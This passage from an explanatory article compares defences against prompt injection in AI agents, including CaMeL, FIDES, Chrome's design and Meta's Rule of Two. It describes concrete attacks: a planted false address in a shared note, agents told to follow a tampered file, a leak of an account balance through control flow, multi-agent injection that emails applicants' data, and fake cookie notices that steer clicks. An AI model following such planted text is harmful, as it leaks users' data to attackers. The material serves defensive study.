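5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, the values and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

The hospital assistant's designers could have used such tags to keep the knowledge-base article marked as outside text after it entered the orchestrator.

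### The address in Bob's note

Suppose a user asks her assistant to "send the minutes to the address in Bob's note", and an attacker has added a line to the note. The privileged model writes this program:

```
note    = read_file("Bob's note")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", note)
minutes = read_file("Minutes")
send_email(to=address, attachment=minutes)
```

If the planted line also contains a request for the payroll file, CaMeL does not open the file. An ordinary agent reads the note before it chooses its next step, so the line could lead it to open the payroll file. In CaMeL, the privileged model finishes the program before the interpreter opens the note. The quarantined model reads the line, but it can only return an email address, and no step in the program fetches the payroll file.

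The planted line could instead give a false address for Bob. The quarantined model returns that address, and the program sends the minutes to it while following the steps the user asked for. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this weakness in the dual-LLM pattern. In CaMeL, the address carries the note's tag, so a policy can stop the email and ask the user to approve an unfamiliar recipient. If she approves without checking, the attacker gets the minutes.

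The tag records where the address came from, not whether it is correct, so the policy also interrupts her when Bob really has a new address. An operator could avoid this by treating the project's notes as trusted, but then the false address would pass too.

| What the note contains | Dual LLM alone | CaMeL, notes untrusted | CaMeL, notes trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for the payroll file | No effect | No effect | No effect |
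| A false address for Bob | Attacker gets the minutes | User has to approve the address | Attacker gets the minutes |
| Bob's real new address | Bob gets the minutes | User has to approve the address | Bob gets the minutes |

The attacker's text passes from the shared note to a model that has no tools, and the harm occurs through the email tool. The policy on that tool therefore determines whether the attack succeeds.

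### The guarantee and its gaps

Debenedetti and colleagues claim "strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration" for CaMeL. The strongest of these guarantees is control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues define in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) as confining an agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches the program takes.

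For some requests, this guarantee gives almost no protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose the actions. Injections succeeded this way in two runs with the policies switched off.

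The protection of secrets also has gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a leak that, in simplified form, works as follows. A program sets a variable to "rich", changes it to "poor" if an account balance is low, and sends an email if the variable is still "rich". When the balance is high, the interpreter skips the line that changes the variable, so it never tags the variable as depending on the balance. The email then goes out and reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text makes it count as trusted.

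An attacker can't write the program, so the balance leaks only if the plan happens to allow it. The lost tag is more worrying, because programs often build messages from smaller pieces. Engineers can repair both faults, but CaMeL has no mathematical proof ruling out others. Garby and colleagues have a reason to look for faults in CaMeL, because they offer a rival system that does have such a proof, but anyone can check the examples.

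### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings (office work, Slack, banking and travel), with 35 attacker goals. It measures how much useful work an agent does and how often injections succeed. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. According to Garby and colleagues, two injections succeeded in the original evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a document that the attacker had changed. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews, but the benchmark's text search counted the quotation as a successful attack.

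Later reruns confirm CaMeL's security but show a large loss of usefulness. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each with two models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run of all 97 tasks.

| Rerun of CaMeL | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, policies off | 67% and 71% | 5 of 622 |
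| Garby and colleagues, policies on | 37.5% with both models | 0 of 588 |
| *SecureClaw* | 30% | 0 of 629 |

The banking results have a margin of error of more than 20 points either way because there are only 16 tasks. Still, Garby and colleagues cite another team's test on the Slack tasks, in which CaMeL completed 7 of 21. All these figures come from developers of competing systems. *SecureClaw*'s own system completed 59 of the 97 tasks.

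The fixed plan accounts for much of the security. In the banking setting, 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack require a tool call or file access that the program would never contain. Only the other 47 test the policies, so a headline figure of zero successful attacks covers both easy and hard cases.

Peters-Gill and colleagues compared performance with and without CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents share. With no policies switched on, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models are apparently better at writing a program for data they haven't seen. But even they can't complete a task that a policy forbids, so the loss in the banking tests may not shrink in the same way.

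CaMeL also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), so a task that normally costs 2p would cost about 5.5p. Using a smaller quarantined model can reduce this cost. If that model runs on the user's computer, the privileged model's provider never sees the user's documents.

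### Somebody has to write the policies

Debenedetti and colleagues list both the work of writing and maintaining policies and the fatigue of users who have to approve too many actions as limitations. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, is nervous about any design that requires end users to think about policies. The kettle shop would need only a few rules for its two tools. An office assistant with 40 tools would need far more, and each new tool would need a policy that fit the others.

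The tools also need better documentation. Most agents can work out the structure of a tool's output by looking at it, but the privileged model has to write code for that output in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the returned data to every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before it runs. It converts the program into a map of possible paths, and a model checker (software that examines every path) looks for one that breaks a rule. If a rule forbids sending email to an address taken from untrusted text, the program for Bob's note fails the check before any tool runs. The privileged model then receives a description of the forbidden path and can try again, perhaps by looking up Bob's address in the user's contacts.

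The rules can also cover the order of steps, as the shop's server does for refunds. For example, a rule can let a security team's agent disconnect a computer from the network only after someone approves. CaMeLoT rejects some safe programs because it considers paths that a loop would never take in practice. It can draft rules from plain language, but somebody still has to decide which rules the organisation needs.

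### Several agents, or a screen

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarising the job applicants. A coordinating agent got the data from a database agent, had it summarised, and put the summary into a message to a notification agent. The notification agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model read the whole message as a trusted request. The message included a line an attacker had planted in the database, and the notification agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

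The researchers' remedy splits each message into an instruction, which the next privileged model reads, and sealed values, which that model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacks per model. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the remedy. On AssetOpsBench, the remedy reduced the share of completed tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points.

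Planning is harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, because the planner can't know which windows and pop-ups will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote branches for many possible screens. The average program contained 41.1 tool calls, compared with 4.9 on AgentDojo. The researchers, two of whom also worked on CaMeL, report that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure counts a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeds. With a single attempt, the figure was 28%.

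Their agent was also vulnerable to what they call branch steering. The program already had a branch for dealing with cookie notices, so when an advertisement imitated one, the agent clicked through to the attacker's website. The attack added no new step to the plan. Policies help little here, because a click's position on the screen doesn't show what the click will do.

### Related designs in products

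In May 2026, Microsoft added a related system called FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. FIDES comes from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). It labels each piece of content by whether it is trusted and how confidential it is. The model chooses its steps as it goes, and before each tool call, code checks the labels against that tool's rules.

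Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads public bug reports. A planted report may cause the agent to open a file of passwords, but FIDES then treats everything in the context window as private and blocks the agent from posting public comments. By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model and has a quarantined model process it instead.

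FIDES is less precise than CaMeL, which tags values separately. Once untrusted text enters the context window, a FIDES agent can't use protected tools for the rest of the run without approval, even for an unrelated step that CaMeL could allow. FIDES also treats unlabelled tool output as trusted and public, so a forgotten label removes the protection without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse that default.

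Google's Chrome browser has a looser version of the separation. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model that approves or rejects each action the browser's agent proposes. This model sees a description of the action but no web pages. CaMeL partly inspired it, but Chrome's planning model still reads web pages, so a malicious page can change the plan, and the second model must then reject the harmful actions. Chrome also has some fixed rules, including one that restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones. This should block addresses that contain stolen data, like those in EchoLeak.

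### What each design gives up

CaMeL belongs to a wider family of restrictive designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., June 2025) describes several patterns that limit agents' actions to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think the added security is worth the loss of usefulness. In the strictest case, the kettle shop could let its model choose only from ten prepared replies. A planted review could at worst cause the wrong reply, but the assistant couldn't help with an unusual problem.

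Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) restricts combinations of abilities instead. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three abilities, a person should supervise it. The rule extends Willison's three conditions for data theft to agents that can do damage without sending data out. Sending the minutes to the address in Bob's note needs all three, so under Meta's rule someone would have to supervise every such request. CaMeL requires her attention only when the address is unfamiliar.

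An agent with only two of the abilities can still do harm, although a diagram reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every pair "Safe". For example, an agent that reads web pages and posts public replies for a company could publish an attacker's false claim even if it can't access anything private.

| Design | What it prevents | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared replies only | Any reply or action outside the list | Help with anything unusual |
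| Dual LLM | Untrusted text choosing the tools | Tasks in which the text has to determine the next step |
| CaMeL | The same, plus transfers of data that a policy forbids | The same tasks, plus useful transfers that the policy also blocks |
| FIDES | Use of protected tools after reading untrusted text | Those tools for the rest of the run, unless someone approves |
| Rule of Two | All three abilities in one unsupervised session | Unattended work that needs all three |

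### Filters and training

Filters and training are meant to stop the model from following planted text at all. The agent can still change its plan as it reads, so it loses little usefulness, and the operator has few policies to write. Published filters have failed against attackers who adapt to them, according to work by Nasr and colleagues that Foerster and colleagues cite. Willison considers even a 99% detection rate a failure in application security, because an attacker will keep looking for the other 1%.

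People who defend layered protection accept that each layer has gaps. Parker writes that Chrome's combination of fixed rules and models is meant to make attacks "difficult and costly". Chrome's detector can't catch everything, but it can stop widely copied attacks. Filters could also make a design like CaMeL easier to use. If 1,000 crude injections a month each led to a request for approval, a filter that caught 95% of them would leave the user with 50 requests, few enough that she might read them.

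Training has helped. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks on agents without CaMeL succeeded 36.1% of the time when the agents used GPT-4.1 and never when they used GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5 might fail against stronger attacks designed for it. An agent that can pay suppliers therefore still needs a limit enforced outside the model.

### Threats that separation leaves open

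CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. This suits a personal assistant, whose user is the likely victim of an attack. In the kettle shop, the user may be a dishonest customer, so the shop's server must still check every refund. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes screening users' prompts, but this would have the usual weaknesses of a filter.

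Separating instructions from data leaves four other problems largely unsolved:

- *System prompt disclosure.* If the operator's instructions are in the privileged model's context window, a user can ask for them directly. No untrusted document is involved.
- *Over-compliance.* When someone openly asks for a sexualised image of a stranger, the program carries out the request faithfully, unless a policy on the image tool forbids it.
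- *Hallucination.* The quarantined model may return an address that appears nowhere in Bob's note. A policy on recipients could catch that mistake, but no tag shows that a sentence in a reply is false.
- *False data in trusted form.* A planted review can still give a customer the wrong returns period, since the harm requires no forbidden tool call. In the payment task, the user tells the agent to obey a document that the attacker has changed. Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' own agent, out of 1,296 attempts, worked this way.

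### Monitoring the whole application

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that operators should treat failures as a normal part of running these applications and watch for them after release. Their position paper covers 14 categories of threat, including data leakage, misinformation and misuse, and links attack methods to the records that could reveal them. To detect planted documents, the operator would log which passages the search returned, how they ranked, where they came from and whether their text had changed. The log could show, for example, that somebody had edited Bob's note just before the assistant took an address from it.

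Some of the proposed signals are easy to evade. For example, an attacker can get past a search for commanding phrases in retrieved text by wording the instructions differently, as the EchoLeak researchers did. An alert may also come too late to recall the minutes.

Zhang and colleagues consider the lack of such monitoring the main barrier to trustworthy use, ahead of any limits in the models. That claim seems too strong for an agent that makes payments, because a simple check on the amount can prevent a loss that monitoring would only record. Their case is stronger for false answers and over-compliance, which carry no suspicious tag.
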